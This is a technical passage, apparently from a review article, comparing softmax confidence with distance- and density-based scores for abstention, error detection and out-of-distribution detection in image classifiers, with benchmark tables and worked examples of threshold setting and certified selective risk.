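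Studies of larger photographs give similar but weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared uncertainty scores on ImageNet with human annotators' disagreement about each image. Almost all the scores had rank correlations with this disagreement of 0.37 to 0.46. The exception was the Mahalanobis score, which had no correlation, as expected of a score that ignores ambiguity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, for instance because they show several objects. Confidence and related scores separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

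### Where distance and density fall short

The evidence that distance or density detects unfamiliar inputs is less consistent. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the density score from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty was the worst of 18 methods at telling mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. A blurred photograph of a dog is much less unfamiliar than a shoe given to a digit classifier, but the corruption still reduced accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis score was the best, but they had tuned it on the same corruptions, and its lead disappeared when they made the corruptions stronger. They also found that the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 often failed to predict the ranking on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 results above may not hold on other datasets.

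Unfamiliar classes can be just as hard to detect if they resemble familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, because the network's training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats. They also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate the best result any score based on those features could achieve. On difficult sets, even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two, and its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score in the largest network they tested.

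Stronger regularisation may not help much. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation meant to keep different inputs apart. For methods that preserve distances, including spectral normalisation, strength did not correlate strongly with how well the scores detected unfamiliar inputs. Postels and colleagues suspect that the reliance on pixel distances is the cause. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, still describes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty as separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but it also repeats the 2021 paper's warning that such scores are sensitive to architecture and training.

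Postels and colleagues also tested whether density could identify wrong answers. On a mixture of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, density separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, against 0.782 for entropy. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, where the network had to classify every pixel, density had an AUROC of 0.467, worse than guessing, while the softmax score reached 0.854. Features reflect many properties of an image, such as how dark the scene is, that have no bearing on whether the prediction is right. A change in the light can therefore make a road look unfamiliar even when the network still classifies it correctly.

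## Measured detection of errors and of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs separately because the two don't always coincide. Tests for mistakes use only familiar data. Tests for unfamiliar inputs use a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data, and it doesn't matter whether the classifier labels the familiar inputs correctly. A joint test uses the same mixture, but the score should separate correct predictions from both mistakes on familiar inputs and all inputs from classes the network never learned.

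A score that works perfectly for abstention can look mediocre when tested only on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a score ranks every mistake on a familiar input above every unfamiliar input, and every unfamiliar input above every correct prediction. Some threshold then separates the correct predictions from the rest. But ranking familiar mistakes above unfamiliar inputs lowers the score's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the classifier gets 77% of familiar inputs right, that AUROC is only 0.77.

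In the joint test, the winner can depend on the mixture. Let $A_E$ be the AUROC for separating mistakes from correct predictions, and $A_U$ the AUROC for separating unfamiliar inputs from correct predictions. If mistakes make up a share $e$ of the inputs that should be flagged, the joint AUROC is

$$A = e\,A_E + (1-e)\,A_U .$$

In an invented example, a probability score has $A_E = 0.90$ and $A_U = 0.80$, and a distance score has $A_E = 0.60$ and $A_U = 0.95$. If errors and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the probability score has the higher weighted average, 0.85 compared with 0.78. If errors are only a tenth of the inputs to be flagged, the distance score has the higher average, 0.92 compared with 0.81. The two averages are equal when errors make up a third of those inputs.

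Many joint tests instead use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. The AURC for the ten invented inputs tabulated near the start is 0.153, or 153 in the thousandths that most papers use. The lowest possible value with three errors in ten is 65, which the classifier would have reached if its three mistakes had come last in the ranking. AURC improves with both better ranking and higher accuracy. Excess AURC removes most of the effect of accuracy by subtracting the lowest possible value, which leaves 88 here.

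### Softmax confidence in the older benchmarks

Researchers call unfamiliar classes "near" if they resemble the training classes, as tulips resemble roses, and "far" if they belong to a different kind of image, such as photographs of house numbers. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, built test sets of both kinds. They first used CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, such as flowers. They trained networks on two classes from each group and used the other 60 classes as near inputs. The far inputs were house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, textures and random noise. A second, larger benchmark had 200 familiar and 200 near classes from ImageNet.

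Kim and colleagues left the Mahalanobis score out of their main comparison because it did poorly in preliminary checks. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.982 for separating CIFAR-100 from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. But the small copies of those photographs in common use contained artificial noise from faulty resizing, which made them easy to detect regardless of what they showed. When Kim and colleagues resized the originals properly and compared them with their own 40 familiar classes, the AUROC was 0.518, hardly better than guessing. The familiar classes also differed from those in the earlier work, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

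Of the remaining methods, OpenMax was the closest to a distance rule. It adjusts the softmax output according to how far an input lies from its class average. On the ImageNet benchmark, it beat plain confidence on far photographs of objects (an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.831) and places (0.860 against 0.833). It did worse on pictures of food (0.675 against 0.807) and on the near classes (0.756 against 0.775). It was also worse at detecting mistakes (an AURC of 59 against 42) and in the joint test (621 against 586).

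On the CIFAR benchmark, OpenMax was far worse than confidence at detecting mistakes, with an AURC of 163 against 75. Yet the joint AURCs, which also count unfamiliar inputs, were 769 and 773, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The test sets contain 4,000 familiar images, of which the network gets about 1,000 wrong, and 29,640 unfamiliar ones. Mistakes are therefore about 3% of the inputs to be flagged, so even a large difference in detecting them hardly changes the joint AURC. For a camera that sees a new kind of object once a week, almost all the inputs to be flagged would be mistakes.

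Near inputs were the hardest to detect. In both benchmarks, no method detected them much better than confidence did, and the networks' average confidence was slightly higher on near images than on the familiar images they misclassified. Some far images also produced systematic errors. The CIFAR networks assigned many kinds of texture to the class "forest".

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that most work on detecting unfamiliar inputs is meant to prevent mistakes but never tests for them. Their benchmark used six familiar datasets, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and microscope images of tissue. The test images included ordinary familiar ones, corrupted ones, new varieties of familiar classes, and new classes. For a classifier of apes and bears, a new breed of ape is a new variety that it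 can still classify correctly, while a meerkat is a new class.

The table compares Mahalanobis distance with confidence on vision transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. It gives AURC in thousandths, where lower is better, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The network used for Mahalanobis distance was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
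|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Familiar classes, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of familiar classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, near (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, far (Tiny ImageNet) | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, far (house numbers) | 456 | 470 |

Confidence had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance on all six familiar datasets and in every test with corrupted images or new varieties. The gap was sometimes large, as on ordinary wildlife photographs, where the values were 86 and 188. Mahalanobis distance did better in most of the tests with new classes, though not on the wildlife photographs or on house numbers. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier misclassified, so those results don't measure how well a score detects mistakes and new classes together.

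They found that no published method, including several designed specifically to detect mistakes, beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. One of these, ConfidNet, had seemed better than averaging confidence over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). ConfidNet ranked its own network's mistakes better, but training with dropout made the other network more accurate, which left fewer mistakes to detect. By AURC, the dropout method did better on both CIFAR datasets.

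They also found that rounding can reverse the ranking of softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit leads the next by more than about 17. Inputs with leads of 18 and 30 therefore get the same confidence, although the model is more likely to be wrong on the first. The transformer trained on CIFAR-10 was right 98.8% of the time and often had leads this large. The AURC of its confidence score, where lower is better, was 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic, 3.48 in 32-bit and 7.61 in 16-bit. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, which is worse than confidence in 64-bit arithmetic but better than confidence in 32-bit, the usual setting. Using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax can reduce the problem.

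OpenOOD, a widely used collection of test datasets and methods that reached version 1.5 in 2023, covers only the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenOOD's datasets to build a joint test, reports that no method was consistently best on OpenOOD across all the measures.

### Joint tests and error detection since 2025

Li, Sha and colleagues combined each familiar test set with near or far unfamiliar images. They counted accepting any unfamiliar image as a mistake and defined coverage as the share of familiar images on which the classifier acted. For CIFAR-100, the near images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, the near images came from two sets of new classes chosen to be difficult, and the far ones included plants,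 animals and textures. The table gives AURC for three scores, each used alone.

| Familiar data and network | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | $k$-th nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 203 | 340 | 221 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 368 | 465 | 347 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | near | 241 | 252 | 261 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | far | 98 | 99 | 103 |

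Confidence performs better than both distance scores in three of the four rows. The nearest-neighbour score is best only for CIFAR-100 with far images, and all three are almost level for ImageNet with far images. Values in different rows aren't comparable, because AURC also rises with the number of unfamiliar images in the test. The researchers chose every method's settings using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, which helped the distance scores somewhat. Combining a distance score with confidence worked better than using either alone, mainly on far images.

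Changing the network affected AURC more than changing the score did. With DINOv3, a much larger transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the AURC of plain confidence fell from 241 to 168 on the near test and from 98 to 48 on the far test. Accuracy on familiar images rose from 81.8% to 86.9%, which accounts for part of the improvement. But higher accuracy doesn't always mean better abstention. Training the small CIFAR-100 network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% but worsened the AURC of confidence on the near test from 202 to 258.

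Separate tests for unfamiliar inputs and errors show where distance performs worse than confidence. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, fine-tuned two networks on CIFAR-100. In the transformer, Mahalanobis distance on the last features separated photographs of places from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.84 for confidence. Both reached 0.90 on images of house numbers. For detecting the network's own mistakes, distance scored 0.72 and confidence 0.90. In the older convolutional network, VGG16, distance did worse than confidence on all three tests, and its AUROC for mistakes was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

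Even confidence left many mistakes undetected. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, it also accepted 65% of VGG16's mistakes and 57% of the transformer's. Capelli and colleagues propose a score based on whether the activity in many layers resembles what is usual for the predicted class. It lowered these shares to 63% and 55%, but in both networks its AUROC for detecting mistakes was lower than that of confidence.

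A detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input can fail badly on another. One version of the Mahalanobis method weights the distances from several layers and learns the weights from examples of unfamiliar data. In experiments with a transformer, weights learned from photographs of places gave an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting other photographs of places. Weights learned from images of house numbers gave 0.03 on the same task, so the detector scored nearly every photograph of a place as more familiar than the familiar images.

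*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of error detection. It focuses on confident mistakes, which confidence thresholds miss. The test images all showed classes that the ImageNet networks had learned, but in unusual forms, such as blurred or noisy photographs, drawings, sculptures, and natural photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify. The table gives the AUROC for separating mistakes from correct predictions, averaged over 77 test conditions.

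| Network | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | $k$-th nearest neighbour | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.826 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.525 | 0.836 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.776 | 0.684 | 0.807 |

Confidence performed best in every network, by a wide margin over the two plain distance scores. The performance of those two scores also varied a great deal between networks, and Mahalanobis distance ranged from fairly good in ConvNeXt-B to worse than guessing in ViT-B/16. The Trust Score, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, performed much closer to confidence. This fits the earlier account of what each score measures. A drawing of a dog can lie far from all the training photographs and still be clearly closer to the dogs than to any other class, in which case the prediction is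 probably right.

Distance might detect mistakes better than confidence does, because features contain much more information than a single probability. A small change in the features affects confidence only if it has a component along one direction, the gradient of the confidence. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so near any input there are 767 independent directions in which confidence stays the same to a first approximation. Mistakes could differ from correct predictions in any of these directions. Shin and Kim tested whether they do by varying how they measured distance and then combining each version with confidence.

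In ViT-B/16, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the training data as a whole raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. Most of the useful information in the distance to a class was thus already in the softmax output, which training had shaped to separate the classes. The distance score added information from the directions that remain after removing those in which the training features vary most. Neither score can detect a mistake if the features are typical of the wrong class in every direction.

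Distance has a clearer advantage when someone deliberately produces confident mistakes. Capelli and colleagues altered images with projected gradient descent, which searches for the small pixel changes that most increase the classifier's loss. In their transformer, Mahalanobis distance detected the successful attacks with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for confidence. Confidence did better on another attack, which stops once the wrong class is barely ahead of the right one, with an AUROC of 0.95 to distance's 0.74.

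### The objection that both families answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score is suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, an assumption all these comparisons rely on for at least one of them. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and confidence measures how sure the network is about which familiar label to assign. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, and they argue that no small change to the scores will fix this.

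For distance, their simplest example is the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, whose Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs although the classifier itself was 95% accurate. In larger networks, they used the linear classifier described earlier to measure the overlap. They call it an oracle because it is trained on examples of the unfamiliar data, which a real abstention rule would have to detect without having seen any. They treat its remaining error on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near classes, as irreducible for every score based on the same features. Strictly, this claim is too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary, whereas Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour rules have curved boundaries and could in principle do better. The result is still good evidence of overlap, because the oracle had training examples that an ordinary rule lacks.

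Besides overlap, irrelevant directions can hide a real difference, a problem that Ren and colleagues found and that can be severe. Suppose there are 512 directions, familiar features have a standard deviation of 1 in each, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. The shift adds 16 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But the squared distances of familiar inputs average 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so the AUROC is only about 0.64. It would be about 0.88 with 32 directions that included the shifted one, and 0.995 with the shifted direction alone.

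Li and colleagues measured the effect by computing the principal directions of familiar and unfamiliar features together and keeping only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 largest, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and, in the transformers, closed almost all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of plants and animals considerably worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, brought little or no improvement in the transformers.

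A perfect model of the familiar data wouldn't solve this either. Let $q(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $u(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,u(x)}{\pi\,u(x) + (1-\pi)\,q(x)} .$$

The ranking depends on the ratio of $u$ to $q$. A density rule uses only $q$, which gives the same ranking if $u$ is constant, meaning that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere.

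Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single feature that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct density, both very low and very high values look unfamiliar, and the AUROC is 0.86. Under a badly wrong model that places the familiar mean far to the left, higher values always look less familiar, which is correct in this example, and the AUROC is 0.92. They found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis method with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted familiar features worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

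A network can assign low confidence to a familiar image and high confidence to an unfamiliar one. The low AUROC of about 0.6 for separating familiar photographs with several valid labels from unfamiliar ones is an example of the first problem. As an example of the second, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified many images of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Large ImageNet networks gave pictures of striped textures the same range of confidence as ordinary familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

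### Remedies tested against the objection

Larger networks and more varied training data reduce the problem slowly. At the same threshold, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images. The largest network in the comparison, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, accepted 56%. In a comparison of 12 networks, the best of six scores always did worse than the oracle, and irrelevant directions accounted for much of the difference.

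Some of the gain from pretraining may come from networks having already been trained on the "unfamiliar" classes. In another comparison, of 54 networks, detection generally improved along with accuracy, but networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detection without being much more accurate. The test set, ImageNet-OOD, consists of images from ImageNet-21K. Such pretraining still helps a practical system, provided that the pretraining data include the new kinds of input it will receive.

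Li and colleagues summed normalised confidence and Mahalanobis distance. The combined score improved the detection of textures for several networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on images of plants and animals. Where the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap completely, confidence and distance fail on the same images.

Their argument against measuring disagreement between models is more theoretical. They reason that with unlimited familiar data, the model's parameters become certain and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this by training a classifier to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one setting. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance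 of an ordinary classifier.

This holds for a model with few parameters that the familiar data can determine, but it doesn't necessarily hold for more flexible models. In Young's toy problem, no amount of data from position 0 reduces the uncertainty at position 1. Mukhoti and colleagues' five networks likewise disagreed in the region without training data. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much real networks disagree about unfamiliar images.

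The experiments gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues got their best joint results by averaging the softmax output of five networks, which lowered AURC (lower is better) from 773 for single networks to 732 on the CIFAR benchmark, and from 586 to 570 on the ImageNet one. But averaging also raised accuracy, from 74% to 79% on CIFAR, and they scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged output, not by how much the networks disagreed. Jaeger and colleagues tested disagreement directly, measuring it as mutual information across 50 runs with dropout. Mutual information should have been especially good at detecting new classes, but on new animals in the wildlife photographs its AURC was 218, compared with 175 for the average entropy of the runs.

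Training on examples of unfamiliar data improves detection when the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later. In outlier exposure, the network trains on a collection of outliers and learns to give every class equal probability on them. Kim and colleagues found that this raised the AUROC for textures from 0.71 to 0.98 on the CIFAR benchmark, but slightly lowered it for near classes, from 0.72 to 0.71. Li and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost more than 10% in accuracy on images of familiar classes that were altered or came from a different source, because it had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs.

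An extra class for unfamiliar inputs has the same limitation, for the reason Dalitz gave. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### When the aim is fewer mistakes

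Someone who wants the classifier to make fewer mistakes needs a different probability from the one that Li and colleagues ask for. If every answer to an unfamiliar input is wrong, the chance that acting on input $x$ leads to a mistake is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) = P(U \mid x) + \bigl(1 - P(U \mid x)\bigr)\bigl(1 - \max_k \eta_k(x)\bigr) ,$$

where $P(U \mid x)$ is the probability that the input is unfamiliar and $\eta_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ if it is familiar. Suppose one image has a 30% chance of being unfamiliar, but its class would be 95% certain if it were familiar. Another image is almost certainly familiar, with a 1% chance of being anything else, but its most likely class has a probability of only 0.6. Acting on the first is wrong 34% of the time, and acting on the second 41%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would rank them the other way round.

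Part of the evidence against confidence is weaker if the goal is to avoid wrong labels rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector of distribution change shouldn't reject a familiar photograph with several plausible labels, but a classifier can reasonably abstain on one because it will often choose the wrong label. Accepting an input from a new source can also be reasonable. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, confidence also accepted about 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model can get those pairs right, and the share it accepts doesn't show how many mistakes it makes. Li and colleagues say that for noisy images or images from another hospital, a correct answer is often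 preferable to a warning.

The objection still applies fully to new classes, where every answer is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often such inputs arrive. On their average figures, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of inputs belong to new classes, they make up 0.7% of accepted inputs, which is less than the ordinary error rate of most of the networks above. If 20% do, they make up 15%, and ranking familiar inputs better cannot remove those mistakes.

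## How often each rule acts and how often it abstains

Most of these comparisons average over all thresholds or use one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so they don't show how often a classifier would abstain in practice. Few papers count abstentions for both kinds of rule, and no study appears to establish the common view that distance rules generally abstain less often than probability rules. That view follows from how the two scores treat ambiguous inputs, but only under certain conditions.

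A distance rule usually acts on an ambiguous input if the training set contained plenty like it. The Mahalanobis score that Weiss and colleagues tested usually rated ambiguous digits as more familiar than ordinary ones. Another of their scores, which estimates how dense the predicted class's training features are around an input, did so even more often, rating the ambiguous digit as less familiar in only 17% of pairs. With either score, a threshold strict enough to make the classifier abstain on most ambiguous digits would probably make it abstain on an even larger share of ordinary ones.

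A probability rule abstains on every near-tie, including those the classifier would get right. If the two leading classes have true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the rule withholds an answer that would be right 55% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.9, it also withholds answers that would be right 89% of the time.

### Close and well-separated classes

How many near-ties there are depends on how much the classes overlap, which the two-class example can show if its centroids move. With centroids at $(-a, 0)$ and $(a, 0)$, the log of the ratio of the class probabilities is $2a x_1$. Confidence is therefore below 0.9 in the strip where $|x_1| < w$, with $w = \ln 9 / (2a)$. For inputs from class B, $x_1$ has a mean of $a$ and a standard deviation of 1, so the probability rule abstains on a share

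$$\Phi(w - a) - \Phi(-w - a)$$

of them, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. The share for class A is the same by symmetry. Moving the centroids apart narrows the strip and also moves most inputs away from it.

The table compares this with the distance rule, which still abstains when the nearest centroid is more than 2.45 away. All the inputs are familiar.

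| Centroids | Probability rule abstains | Distance rule abstains | Error rate without abstaining | Selective risk, probability rule | Selective risk, distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 52% | 3.4% | 15.9% | 3.7% | 16.1% |
| ±2 | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| ±3 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 0.13% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With centroids at ±1, the common view holds by a wide margin. The probability rule abstains on more than half of the inputs, and the classifier would have been right on 73% of those. This lowers selective risk from 15.9% to 3.7%. The distance rule abstains on very few inputs, and its selective risk is slightly higher than the error rate without abstaining, because it mainly abstains on inputs at the outer edges of the two classes, where the classifier is nearly always right.

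The two rules abstain equally often, on about 4% of inputs, when the centroids are at about ±2.2. The probability rule abstains more often when the classes are closer than that, but at ±3 the distance rule abstains about 13 times as often. The distance rule also has the lower selective risk at ±3, because an input that falls on the other class's side is usually far from both centroids. Its abstention rate barely changes with the separation between classes. The rate never exceeds 5%, because each disc contains 95% of its class, and it is slightly lower when the classes are close, because some inputs outside their own class's disc fall inside the other one.

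Trained networks often behave as if their classes were well separated. The network in Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 held-out photographs, so its confidence was below 0.9 on at most 19% of them. Some of this was overconfidence, since its accuracy on the same photographs was only 92.4%.

The cutoff affects the abstention rate as much as the distance between the classes does. With centroids at ±2, the probability rule abstains on 1.1% of familiar inputs if the cutoff is 0.6 and on 20% if it is 0.99.

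### Conventions for setting thresholds

Many designers set the cutoff using the mistakes that the classifier makes on labelled data, and few simply pick a number like 0.9. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) does this for a detector of hateful posts, which sends a post to a human reviewer when its confidence is below the cutoff. The study tuned the cutoff on ordinary English posts to keep errors within a set limit, and used the resulting value, 0.965, in every later test. In the two-class example with centroids at ±2, the same cutoff would make the classifier abstain on 12% of familiar inputs.

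Distance thresholds more often come from the distances of familiar inputs alone. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes two such methods. One uses the fact that squared Mahalanobis distances from a Gaussian class follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 95% of familiar inputs fall below 5.99, the square of the 2.45 in the example. With 512 features, 95% fall below about 566. If the features are not Gaussian, the share of familiar inputs that the classifier withholds may be well above or below 5%.

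The other method sets each class's threshold to the largest distance from any example in the class to its nearest cluster centre. The classifier then acts on every example used to set the threshold, and it will seldom abstain on new familiar inputs either. Conventions like these probably explain much of the common view. If a designer sets a distance rule to accept nearly all familiar inputs and a probability rule to keep mistakes below a strict limit, the probability rule will usually abstain more.

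A distance rule can also abstain often. Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026), in *What's on My Network?*, trained a language model to name a device's manufacturer from traces of its network traffic. Their rule measures the angle-based (cosine) distance between a device's features and the centroid of the predicted manufacturer. They set the threshold at 0.13, about one standard deviation above the average distance for correct predictions. On 245 expert-labelled devices, the system acted on only 84.8%. Accuracy on the devices it acted on was 0.44 percentage points higher than on the whole set, a gain equivalent to about one device. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test a confidence rule on the same devices, so we can't tell which kind of rule would have abstained more.

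Fixing the abstention rate in advance makes any score abstain on almost the same number of inputs, so scores differ only in which inputs they withhold. *CHASE* (2026), a method for classifying ambiguous sequences, fixes the rate by choosing its threshold on validation data to reach a coverage of 80% or 90%. In the two-class example with centroids at ±2, both rules accept 95% of familiar inputs if the confidence cutoff is about 0.85 and the distance threshold about 2.36. The 5% that the probability rule withholds includes 66% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with 11% for the distance rule.

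This difference leads to different coverage when selective risk is limited. If both rules in the same example must keep selective risk at 1%, the probability rule abstains on 4% of familiar inputs and the distance rule on about 20%. The distance rule needs a tighter threshold to reject enough mistakes, and most of the additional inputs it rejects are ones the classifier labels correctly.

| How the designer sets the thresholds (centroids at ±2) | Probability rule abstains | Distance rule abstains |
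|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9, distance of 2.45 | 6.8% | 4% |
| Each accepts 95% of familiar inputs | 5% | 5% |
| Each keeps selective risk at 1% | 4% | 20% |

The inputs and scores are the same in all three rows, so a claim that one kind of rule abstains more means little unless we know how the designer set the thresholds.

A threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit on a small labelled sample may allow a higher error rate in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from their mass spectra, addresses this with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which keeps selective risk below a target with a chosen probability. The guarantee covers nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances as well as softmax scores. It assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the held-out data used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

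### Coverage under a certified error limit

Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* provides the most direct comparison of the two families' abstention rates because it applies a guarantee of this kind to both in the same network. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and it classified 92.9% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. The distance score rescales each of the 512 features by its standard deviation, then measures how far the photograph lies from the centroid of its predicted class. Each centroid comes from separate photographs that the network classified correctly.

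Entropy separated mistakes from correct predictions much better than distance did, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.822. The relative difference was greatest among the predictions with the lowest scores. The 5,000 photographs with the lowest entropy included 8 mistakes, while the 5,000 with the smallest distance included 48. At 80% coverage, the classifier made 98 mistakes with entropy and 269 with distance.

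To certify a threshold, Gogulapati counted the $m$ photographs that it accepted from a labelled calibration set and the $k$ mistakes among them. The certified bound $U$ on selective risk is the error rate at which so few mistakes would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta' .$$

Here $\delta'$ is 0.05 divided by 315, the number of combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size in the study. With this division, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. For each score, the procedure picks the threshold that accepts the most calibration photographs while keeping $U$ within the target. If no threshold qualifies, the classifier abstains on everything. The table gives the resulting coverage on the test photographs.

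| Target risk | Calibration photographs | Coverage, entropy | Coverage, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 70.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 500 | 80.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 250 | 88.6% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 500 | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 94.0% | 89.3% |

The distance rule abstained more in every row, which is the opposite of the common view. The two zeros in the table come from the calibration set being small. Even if a threshold accepts no mistakes at all, certifying a risk of 5% takes

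$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta'}{\ln 0.95} \approx 171$$

accepted photographs. With 250 calibration photographs, a threshold must therefore accept at least 68% of them without a single mistake, or accept still more if it lets any mistakes through. Among the 7,000 test photographs with the lowest entropy there were 43 mistakes, or about one in every 171, so a run of 171 without any is quite possible. Among the 7,000 with the smallest distance there were 157, or nearly four in every 171.

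Certification also widened the gap between the rules at the 5% target with 1,000 calibration photographs. The selective risks on the test photographs were only 2.1% for entropy and 1.7% for distance, so both rules abstained far more than they needed to. At the looser thresholds in the last row, where the measured risk was about 5%, the distance rule acted on 89.3% of photographs with a selective risk of 5.0%, and the entropy rule acted on 94.0% with a risk of 4.5%. Measured this way, the gap is 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 23 under certification. Part of the larger gap comes from requiring a guarantee, because a designer would not know these test results in advance.

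The 10% target was lenient, because the network misclassified only 7.1% of the photographs even without abstaining. Gogulapati also tested only 21 thresholds per score, with coverage changing by about 5 percentage points from one to the next, so a score that narrowly missed certification at one threshold lost about 5 points of coverage.

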